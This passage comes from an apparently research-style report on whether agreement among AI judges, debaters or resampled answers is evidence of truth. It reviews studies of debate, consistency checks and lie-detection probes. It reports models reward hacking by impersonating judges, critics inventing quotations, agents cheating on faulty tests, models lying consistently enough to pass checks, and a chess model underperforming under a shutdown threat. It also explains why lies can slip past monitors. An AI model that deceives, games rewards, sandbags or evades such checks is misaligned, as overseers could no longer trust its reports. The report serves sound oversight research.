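Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two models after subtracting the agreement expected from each model's overall preference for particular letters. The highest values were about 0.35. If two models each used the four letters equally often, they would match on 25% of strings by chance, and a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they matched on 51%. A general preference for B can't account for this, so something in the individual strings must have led different models to choose the same letter.

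The experiment establishes that models from different developers can agree without responding to the substance of a question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this agreement to shared inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how a model generalises beyond its training data. The experiment doesn't show where these tendencies come from. The models might, for instance, have learned from web text or from post-training on multiple-choice questions to pick a letter that appears in the string. The experiment also can't show how much of the agreement on real questions has the same source.

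Separating the effects of pretraining and post-training would require comparing base models with their post-trained versions on the same questions. If the errors of two base models were weakly correlated and those of their post-trained versions were strongly correlated, post-training would be the likely cause. Kohli's nine judges and the five models of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had all gone through post-training, so those experiments can't separate the two effects. Company names are also a poor guide to which judges are most correlated. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models and the two Meta models each had a correlation of 0.44.

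### When the judges lack the skill

Even fully independent judges need to be competent, and they may not be on some of the questions that matter most for AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

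The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would match the best model's score about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would match it more often. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

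Voting can't make up for this. If nine independent judges were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right 73% of the time. A panel as correlated as Kohli's would gain much less from voting, and judges who did no better than chance would gain nothing.

The researchers' preferences don't prove which proposal would have worked. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time or a web search might improve the models' judgement, but extra votes under the same conditions would not, particularly if the models make the same mistake. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of a shared mistake. When both proposals responded to the same research question, the models seemed to put too much weight on how well each proposal answered it. If every model on a panel did this, the panel could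 unanimously prefer the proposal that stuck closer to the question, even when experienced researchers thought the other one was clearly better.

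## What does it show when debaters or their judges agree?

The judges on those panels never spoke to one another. In debate, models talk before anyone decides, but researchers use the word for two different methods, and agreement means something different in each. In adversarial debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, a claim gains support when an opponent has an incentive to refute it before a judge and fails. In cooperative debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The overseer then trusts the answer they converge on.

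### What an opponent's silence is worth

Suppose one debater makes a claim and the other raises no objection. If the opponent objects to wrong claims with probability q and to right ones with probability f, the likelihood ratio of its silence is

L = (1 − f) / (1 − q).

Suppose 70% of claims are right and the opponent never objects to a right one. If it objects to 90% of wrong claims, the likelihood ratio L is 10, and its silence raises confidence in a claim from 70% to 96%. If it objects to only 20%, L is 1.25 and confidence rises to 74%.

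An objection can defeat a wrong claim only if the claim has a flaw that a short message can point out, the opponent can find it, the opponent gains by stating it, and the judge can recognise it. If each condition holds 80% of the time when the ones before it hold, a wrong claim meets a successful objection only 41% of the time.

A policy's entropy affects whether debaters find a flaw in an answer, not whether the flaw exists. The opponent is often a copy of the same model, so if both sides choose their own answers and the policy gives one answer with probability 0.97, both choose that answer in 94% of debates and have nothing to dispute. Assigning one copy to attack the answer restores the dispute, but that copy may still not know what is wrong.

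### Can a copy find the flaw?

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images, without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. A judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 50% and 79% of its own. If it also accepts every right answer, the likelihood ratio of its acceptance falls from 3.3 for other models' answers to between 1.3 and 2.0 for its own.

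Post-training seems to make models worse at catching their own mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine kinds of task. Filtering a solver's answers through a checker improved accuracy least when a model checked itself and most when the checker came from another family. Reasoning-focused post-training made two generations of Qwen models accept more of their own wrong answers, but made them better at checking other families' work.

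This may be partly because these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs. The errors that remain are then the ones the model missed when checking, and a copy of it is likely to miss them too.

Copies of a model can still find some flaws. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debaters solved 60% to 74% of programming and logic problems alone, but correctly classified 76% to 91% of answers when asked to verify them. Approving every answer would have scored no better than the solving rate, so the models caught some of their own mistakes.

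An objection from a copy is often better evidence than the absence of one. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten AI agents that work through a computer's command line. They almost always checked their work. When a check indicated an error, there was one about 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions also passed the agents' checks.

### Rewarding the opponent for winning

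A defender of debate can reply that the opponent is asked to attack the claim, not to give its usual opinion. A copy that must do this, and is rewarded for winning, has an incentive to search beyond its first answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. They trained one Gemini model both to solve competition-style maths problems, as the generator, and to attack the solutions, as the critic. The judge, a weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on each solution. If a share r of the votes favoured the generator, its reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r.

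Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Training can therefore overcome a copy's tendency to agree.

The critic also made the generator harder to corrupt. Without a critic, the generator's reward rose while its accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs impersonated the judge or another participant. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn gave no better results than having no critic, so training the critic seems to have been essential.

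The fact that a critic objects is weaker evidence when it objects to almost everything. Suppose it objects to 95% of wrong solutions and 90% of right ones. An objection then favours "wrong" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, while silence, which is rare, favours "right" by a ratio of 2. When the critic does object, nearly all the evidence is in the content of the objection, which the judge has to assess.

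The critic in this experiment learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

If a model's most common answer is wrong, assigning sides may also put the copy that defends the right answer at a disadvantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded four models' positions on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they defended a position they already held. The questions had no agreed answers, though, so the study can't show how often this disadvantage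 would mislead a judge.

### Can the judge recognise a real flaw?

Having one judge vote repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. The generator without a critic still learned to fool a judge that voted eight times on every solution.

Early experiments suggested that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who could not see a passage that the debaters could quote. Kenton and colleagues reported little or no gain that same year when the judge could see all the material. An overseer checking a proof or a program can usually see all the material too.

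In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave each model separate chess-style ratings as a debater and as a judge to see how debate changes as models become more capable. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, while debaters' ratings stayed flat, partly because the format can match a persuasive debater with an equally persuasive opponent.

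Engels and colleagues estimated from their fitted curves that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points in general ability, where the stronger model would win about 91% of ordinary comparisons. The estimate assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and they warn that advanced models might instead collaborate to deceive the judge. Two copies with the same blind spot could also mislead the judge in the same way without planning to.

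Elasky and colleagues looked for when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A proposer answered, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. In three of five debater-judge pairings, adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge also checked less.

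One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. A judge that repeats the critic is like Goldman's follower repeating the guru, so their agreement counts as one opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an overseer can measure both conditions.

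People may make better use of debate than model judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Hearing a single advocate didn't help. The gain overstates how much the debate helped, because people who ignored it and tossed a coin would have risen to about 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would score 57.6% or higher about 9% of the time.

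Among model judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, and most others showed no clear change. The researchers also built panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, telling some to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Panels of seven voting copies did not significantly outperform panels of three. When three copies had to discuss the case and reach consensus, the discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

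In panels of seven copies of the same model, outvoted judges changed their answer during discussion 16.5% of the time if they had been instructed to hold the true belief and 8.6% of the time if they had been instructed to hold the false one. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with 11.1% for the true belief and 27.8% for the false one. Discussion can therefore spread either true or false beliefs, depending on the makeup of the panel.

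### Why discussion need not improve a group's answer

Suppose three agents independently answer a yes/no question, each with a 60% chance of being right. All three agree 28% of the time, and when they do, they are right 77% of the time. If they then copy one another at random until they all agree, the unanimous answer is right only 60% of the time, because random copying doesn't change the average share of right answers. If the outvoted agent always joins the majority instead, the unanimous answer is right 65% of the time, the same as a majority vote without discussion.

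Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a more general result of this kind. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose each of five agents has three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball for each. On average three of the five answers are right, so the agent ends up with six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%.

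Any particular discussion can move the belief. Each urn ends with eight right balls out of ten if all five agents answer correctly, and with three if all five are wrong. These movements cancel out on average, which makes the process a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

The theorem requires that each agent's belief in the right answer match the average belief of the agents it reads. The model also assumes that agents count the answers they read without weighing the arguments for them. Discussion will help if sound arguments persuade more than unsound ones, and will do harm if confident errors persuade more. The theorem therefore describes what to expect unless something in the discussion favours the truth.

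Choi and colleagues compared discussion among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. Across seven tests, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, the best form of discussion 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. The vote's lead came entirely from an arithmetic test. On the other six tests, discussion averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%.

In a follow-up experiment, each agent had to keep its answer once it was right, and average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. An overseer can't use this rule, since it requires the answer key, but the result suggests that discussions often produce right answers that the group later abandons or outvotes.

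### More unanimous mistakes

In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model answered a question, then read one another's responses and revised their answers over three rounds. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses, which separates the effect of reading other responses from that of extra thinking. The experiment used 2,400 questions and three models with about 8 to 10 billion parameters. The accuracy results below cover questions with fixed options and known answers.

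| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reconsidering alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Llama's gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The two rows show that debate produced more unanimous errors than the same amount of thinking alone. They use different baselines, so they don't show how many unanimous errors debate added to those in the first answers.

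Most of the agreement came from outvoted agents giving in. When a group began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. An overseer who saw only the final round would miss the earlier dissenting vote, which could have served as a warning.

The agents often seemed to decide before reasoning about what they had read. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the other responses. In the cases where Qwen later changed its answer, it already gave the new one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. The explanation it would have written afterwards could not have been an independent check. The other agents' reasoning influenced Qwen more than their answers alone did, but the experiment doesn't show whether sound reasoning had more influence than unsound reasoning.

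After twelve rounds of discussion, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at the start were unanimous, compared with about 36% of those whose members reconsidered alone. The three debating agents then counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, so an overseer should count their consensus as one vote. This doesn't by itself prove that discussion did harm, because three agents who all learned the truth from a good argument would also be right or wrong together.

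In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that discussion lowered accuracy when small models marked other models' answers. Groups of three exchanged criticisms for up to five rounds, and no group beat its strongest member working alone. The best group of different models scored 3.3 percentage points below its strongest member, and the best groups of identical models lost 0.7 to 0.8 points. Discussion may have had little to add because the judges could see the reference answer and only had to decide whether a solution matched it. An overseer also may not know which member is strongest.

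Dissent that survives a discussion deserves attention. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies debate 1,754 questions. The debate ended in a 2–1 split on 39% of them, and the lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of these splits. When another language model read the transcripts and decided whether to overturn the vote, it did more harm than good.

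A simple statistical classifier did better, and 81% of its reversals were correct. It used clues such as whether the dissenter had held its position throughout and introduced new arguments. The researchers chose its threshold separately for each test to maximise the gain, so this result may be somewhat inflated. The classifier also needed training on questions with known answers.

### Common origin and contact

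Models can share an error because they have a common origin, such as the same weights or training text, or because one of them read another's answer. Comparing agents that discuss a question with the same agents working alone helps to separate these causes. In the twelve-round experiment by Batra and colleagues, agents that never saw one another's responses counted as 1.70 to 2.10 independent votes out of three, so their common origin and the difficulty of the questions accounted for the loss of about one vote. When the agents could see one another's responses, the count fell most of the way to one.

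An overseer can record every answer before the discussion starts, so that the discussion can't influence the answers. This doesn't remove errors that come from a common source, because those are already present in the first answers.

Comparing teams with individuals isolates the effect of contact only if both receive the same instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), AI agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, and their instructions forbade them to write code that passed it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated by writing such code. In teams, a third cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. The researchers traced that difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, they cheated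 in 30 of 68 cases.

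## Can consistency checks catch a lie?

Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency checks might expose lies as well as mistakes. How well this works depends on why an answer is false.

### Guesses, mistakes and lies

An invented answer, or confabulation, usually changes when the overseer asks the question again. A stable mistake doesn't, because the model represents the answer as true. A lie is a statement the model represents as false.

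*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the differences between guessing, being mistaken and lying with the question of which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. The answer is Intel. In a second version, the user first says they have always been loyal to AMD, Intel's rival. A model that is guessing might name Fairchild, Intel and IBM in three runs of the first version. A mistaken model names AMD in every run of both versions. A lying model names Intel in every run of the first version and AMD in every run of the second.

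The lying model's answers are perfectly consistent within each version, so the overseer can detect the lie only by comparing the two versions, not by repeating either one.

Even then, the overseer may not have found a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may have changed the belief, or it may have produced a reflex with no belief behind it. Smith and Chughtai (2025) use the narrower term "strategic deception" for a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. An overseer who wants the truth also cares about false statements made without such a plan.

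### What each check compares

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which compare several answers to one question, are fairly good tests for confabulation. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, asked a small Llama model each trivia question five times. The model was right about half the time, and the similarity of its five answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79. Like all resampling checks, this method misses the stable errors that Tan and colleagues measured.

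Logical checks compare answers to different questions. If a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, no single set of beliefs fits both answers. A bookmaker could sell the forecaster a bet on passing for 70 cents and a bet on failing for 50 cents, each paying a dollar if it wins, and the forecaster would lose 20 cents whatever happened. But a forecaster that privately gives the bill a 70% chance of passing can report 20% for passing and 80% for failing. The check would miss this lie because the reported probabilities are coherent, which leaves the bookmaker nothing to exploit.

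A third method is to question a copy of the model that has not seen the whole conversation. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, call this cross-examination and use it in debates. Suppose a debater claims that a bridge is safe. When its opponent shows that the bridge can't carry lorries, the debater replies that it meant safe for pedestrians. If the opponent had attacked the footpath instead, the debater could have replied that it meant safe for traffic. A copy of the debater that hasn't seen the objection doesn't know which meaning will be convenient. If the copy answers that "safe" covers lorries, the opponent has caught the debater changing its story.

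A low-entropy policy makes cross-examination better at catching this kind of dodge. An honest debater that always means the same thing by "safe" will match its copy almost every time, so the overseer can't easily blame a mismatch on random sampling. But the check works only if the lie changes with the conversation, because the copy will also tell any lie the model would have told from the start.

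### What a pass rules out

Suppose that, on some topic, 90% of a model's answers are honest and informed, 8% are confabulations and 2% are lies. The overseer asks several times and checks whether the answers match. They match with probability 0.98 if the model is honest and informed, 0.30 if it is confabulating and 0.97 if it is lying. The overall probability of a match is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.882 + 0.024 + 0.0194 = 0.9254.

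Dividing each term by this total gives the probabilities after a pass. The same calculation with the probabilities of a mismatch gives the last column.

| | Before the check | After consistent answers | After inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and informed | 90% | 95.3% | 24.1% |
| Confabulating | 8% | 2.6% | 75.1% |
| Lying | 2% | 2.1% | 0.8% |

Passing the check cuts the probability of confabulation by about two-thirds but barely changes the probability of lying, because an honest model is only 1.01 times (0.98/0.97) as likely as a lying one to give consistent answers. If the results of repeated checks were independent for each kind of answer, five passes in a row would cut the probability of confabulation to about 0.02% but leave the probability of lying at 2.1%. Mistakes the model makes consistently, which the example leaves out, would also survive repeated checks.

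Inconsistent answers are much more informative, raising the chance that something is wrong from 10% to 76%. In this example, though, the problem is nearly always confabulation, and the probability of a lie falls. An overseer who treated every contradiction as a lie would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

### Copies don't need to confer

Police question suspects separately because people who have invented a story together are likely to contradict each other on any detail they didn't settle beforehand. If ten such details come up, and each suspect picks at random from four plausible answers for each, the chance that two suspects match on all ten is less than one in a million.

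Two copies of a low-entropy policy can pass the same test without any preparation, because they have identical weights and usually give the same answer to the same question. If the policy gives its most likely answer to each question with probability 0.97, two copies match on all ten details about 54% of the time, even if every detail is false. Separating the copies doesn't prevent this, because they can agree without communicating.

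Lies are easier to expose by resampling when the policy spreads its probability over several of them. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that a small Llama model instructed to lie spread its predictions over several possible lies, such as Sydney and Perth, while it was still processing the prompt, and then settled on one. If post-training concentrates the policy on one of those lies, resampling no longer produces the differing answers needed to find a contradiction.

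A model may lie in some runs of a prompt and not in others. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) records what a model believes under neutral questioning, then pressures it to state something else. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied in any run, honesty scores were markedly worse than with a single run. That would not happen if each prompt produced either ten lies or none. Repetition can expose these intermittent lies, because a model that lies in 20% of runs will lie at least once in ten runs 89% of the time, usually with honest answers alongside.

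### How many facts must a lie fit?

A defender of consistency checks can reply that repeating a question is a poor way to catch a liar. Someone who falsely claims to have spent Tuesday in Paris has to make the claim fit the weather, the train times and a colleague's memory of Tuesday's meeting. Questions about these related facts should be harder for a liar than for an honest witness, who only has to remember.

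The value of a consistency check depends on how often a lying model contradicts itself. Suppose an overseer asks 20 related questions, and an honest model contradicts itself on 1% of them. If a lying model does so on 10%, it passes all 20 only 12% of the time, compared with 82% for the honest model, so the honest model is 6.7 times as likely to pass. If the lying model contradicts itself on only 2% of questions, it passes 67% of the time, and the honest model is only 1.2 times as likely to pass. These figures assume that contradictions are independent across questions. They won't be if the model has worked out one coherent false story, and asking more questions about that story will add little.

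A false claim is hardest to keep consistent when it has many consequences, the model must work them out from scratch, and the overseer can check some of them against outside facts. It is easier when the claim has few consequences, as when a model denies knowing something and has almost nothing else to keep consistent. A model can also answer every question as if the false claim were true, much as it would when writing a story. It then needs to track only how its imagined world differs from the real one.

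Cooney and colleagues built models that show the difference between repeating a question and varying it. They fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen to treat the user as a woman, or as a man, while denying knowing the user's gender. In one example, when the user asks directly, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then answers that it has no such information. Asking again would probably produce another denial. But when the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model writes "je suis allée", the form for a woman.

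On new tasks where gender mattered only indirectly, one version of Qwen acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases and a newer version did so in 78%, counting both answers and written reasoning. An overseer could use such tasks to expose the lie, but would first have to suspect it. A single translation wouldn't be enough, because an honest model also has to choose a gendered form. The overseer would need many unrelated tasks in which the model's choices all implied the same gender.

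### How well do models keep up a lie?

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) made the most direct measurements in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*. They told several 2024 models to deceive the user and to do so consistently, then gave them 600 trivia, translation and maths questions. After each lie, they gave the model an unrelated task and then a follow-up question, which was a paraphrase of the original for trivia and a new question that built on the false answer for maths and translation.

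OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent. With the instruction in its system prompt, it lied on 71% of the questions it could otherwise answer. It lied again on 91% of the follow-ups, and 75% of those second lies were consistent with the first. About 69% of its original lies were therefore followed by a consistent second lie.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 lied more readily at first, on 80% to 99% of questions, but they lied on only 7% to 8% of follow-ups. Around half of those second lies were consistent with the first, so at most about 5% of the original lies were followed by a consistent lie. A single follow-up would have exposed nearly all the rest, mostly because the model went back to telling the truth.

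These results don't show how fresh copies of a model would perform. The follow-ups came in the same conversation, so each model could read its earlier lie before answering, which a fresh copy could not do. However, the experiments used temperature 0 for every model that allowed it, and at that setting a fresh copy would almost always give the same false answer to the original question.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) examines falsehoods that come from a developer's own training. It studies Chinese models that often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers asked each of 90 questions ten times at temperature 1 and counted a fact as revealed if more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

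Ten answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on honesty examples unrelated to these subjects, the same model revealed 73%. The fine-tuning could not have taught it the missing facts, so it must already have had them, even though asking ten times did not bring them out. Resampling might do even worse on other censored subjects, because the researchers favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions that the models always refused.

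Changing the context also helped. When Casademunt and colleagues put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before a sensitive one, larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 gave more true facts and fewer false ones. Much of the effect may come from filling the context with earlier conversation, since random chat also made the smaller models more honest. This helps an overseer because the new answers can contradict the old ones even though the question is the same.

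### Contradictions without lies

Varied questions produce more contradictions, but some have innocent causes. In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues looked for deception in logic problems that gave the model no reason to deceive. Each problem lists who can contact whom and asks whether one person can reach another through the others. In some problems, one link in the chain is missing, so the answer is no. A follow-up question asks about a shorter stretch of the chain that includes the missing link.

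If a model wrongly treats the long chain as complete but correctly answers that the short one is broken, the researchers count this as deceptive behaviour. They borrow from psychology the idea that easy questions are more likely to reveal what someone really believes. They also compare accuracy on complete and broken chains, and treat a large difference as a sign of a hidden objective, such as inventing links. To cancel out any bias toward answering "yes", they repeat each problem in reverse, asking whether one person cannot contact the other.

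Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people. Both scores tended to rise as the chains grew longer. Deceptive behaviour appeared at 20 people for stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and at 5 for Microsoft's phi-4. Across models, the two overall scores had a correlation above 0.69. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score proves deception by itself, since a model might be unable to solve the longer problem, but they regard high values of both as strong evidence of deception.

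However, an ordinary weakness could raise both scores. Suppose a model loses track of long lists and, half the time, assumes the chain is complete. It gets every complete chain right but only half of the broken ones, which looks like a preference for inventing links. It also answers all the short follow-ups correctly, so its answers on half of the broken chains count as deceptive. Reversing the question doesn't help, because the model is biased towards calling chains complete, not towards saying "yes".

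One of their own results supports this innocent explanation. They added a message in which the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, which gave the model a reason to agree. The two models they tested became more likely to invent links, but the rate of contradictions between long and short questions barely changed and depended much more on the length of the chain.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, ran into a similar problem when collecting about 200,000 examples of lies and honest answers. They asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure and checked whether the answer changed. In tests of whether models flatter the user, many of the changes were random, since a hint sometimes moved the answer towards the user's opinion and sometimes away from it. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information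 about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed.

The same work shows that asking a model "Are you sure?" can add little evidence. In one example, a chess model is told in its system prompt that it will be shut down if it plays too well. It chooses an inferior move, then chooses the same move again when the user asks it to reconsider.

### Looking for the lie inside the model

Even when a model's statements all agree, an overseer can compare them with the model's internal activations. Such lie detectors can be very accurate on the type of lie they were built for but often fail on others, as researchers found with Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of several types of lie by open-weight models. Its successor, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), trained simple probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four types from the original benchmark. The table gives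 the AUROC for a Mistral model. In the last column, the probe had trained on half of the examples of the type it was tested on and read the activations after a follow-up question about deception.

| Type of lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
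| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column suggests that the activations contain information about each type of lie. But an AUROC of 0.13 means the probe rated an honest response as more deceptive than a lie in 87% of pairs. Reversing its scores would help only if the overseer already knew which type of lie to expect. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, reports that all five linear probes tested showed the same kind of reversal on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

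Lies that come from training are harder to detect than lies that come from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is chance. Three detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. One of them fell from 0.85 to chance. It was the method from *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which checks for a pattern in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after a suspected lie.

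A fourth detector, a language model that read the suspect's written reasoning, still scored 0.82. It had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Hopkins and colleagues found that training a detector on more varied lies did little to help it catch types of lie it hadn't seen. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma models to answer whether they had lied, using half of the types of lie in their collection. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned.

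The way an overseer asks matters too. Hopkins and colleagues found that models of every size detected lies better when asked whether an AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" The larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, though some of the lies were easy to spot because the transcript included an instruction to lie.

Casademunt and colleagues saw the same effect in censored models. When they presented a censored model's own answers to it as another model's work, it judged them almost as well as an uncensored model did. But when they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased, it answered yes more often after truthful responses than after false ones.

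## How can an overseer test whether agreement still counts, and restore it?

An overseer can measure how strongly agreement between a model's samples indicates a right answer by testing the model on questions with known answers. The questions should resemble those in real use, and the model version, prompt, temperature and number of samples should be the same. For each question, the overseer records the agreement rate and whether the most common answer is right. The overseer then picks a level of agreement, such as 80%, and calculates its likelihood ratio, which is the share of right answers that reach that level divided by the share of wrong answers that reach it.

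### Ratios from published results

Published studies seldom report those two shares, but by Bayes' rule the ratio also equals the odds that a high-agreement answer is right divided by the odds that any answer is right. In Ding's audit, gpt-4.1 was right on 52% of high-agreement entries and 48% of all entries, so its ratio is (52/48) / (48/52), or about 1.2.

| Voters and level of agreement | Questions that reach it | Right overall | Right at that level | Likelihood ratio |
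|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 on GPQA, at least 80% of samples | 77% | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning on GPQA, at least 80% of samples | 59% | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Kohli's nine judges, unanimous | 31.9% | 72.0% | 90.9% | 3.9 |

The ratios in the last column were calculated for this report from Ding's and Kohli's figures. They illustrate the method but don't rank the voters, because the tasks and levels of agreement differ.

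Such ratios can be very uncertain. Ding's 95% confidence interval for gpt-4.1's error rate at high agreement runs from 40% to 56%. With overall accuracy fixed at 48%, the ratio could be between about 0.85 and 1.6, so agreement at this threshold may have provided no evidence that an answer was correct.

An audit can measure how much more often a model's samples agree on right answers than on wrong ones. The precision of that ratio depends mostly on how many wrong answers reach high agreement. Suppose an overseer audits 300 questions, and the samples are unanimous on 84 of the model's 210 right answers (40%) and 9 of its 90 wrong ones (10%). The ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 7.6. Questions that the model almost always answers correctly are a poor choice for an audit, since they yield few errors.

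Mixing easy and hard questions can make agreement look more useful than it is. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 easy questions and 40 of 100 hard ones. Its samples agree on 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. The ratio of agreement when right to agreement when wrong is therefore 1 within each group, but about 1.8 for the combined set, because the samples agree more often on easy questions, where the model is usually right. An overseer who already knows a question is hard learns nothing from agreement on it. Computing the ratio separately for each level of difficulty avoids this mistake.

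When one model judges another, Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating error rates against correct answers for each pair of judge and judged model, because how much scores are inflated depends on which errors the two share.

### Tests that need no answer key

Without an answer key, an overseer can still look for agreement that has nothing to do with the correct answer. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question or rephrasing it shouldn't change which answer wins. If it does, the model is responding to something other than content. Ding's shuffling test showed that part of the agreement on GPQA came from the positions of the options. A model can pass both tests and still be wrong, because it will repeat a misconception however the question is ordered or worded.

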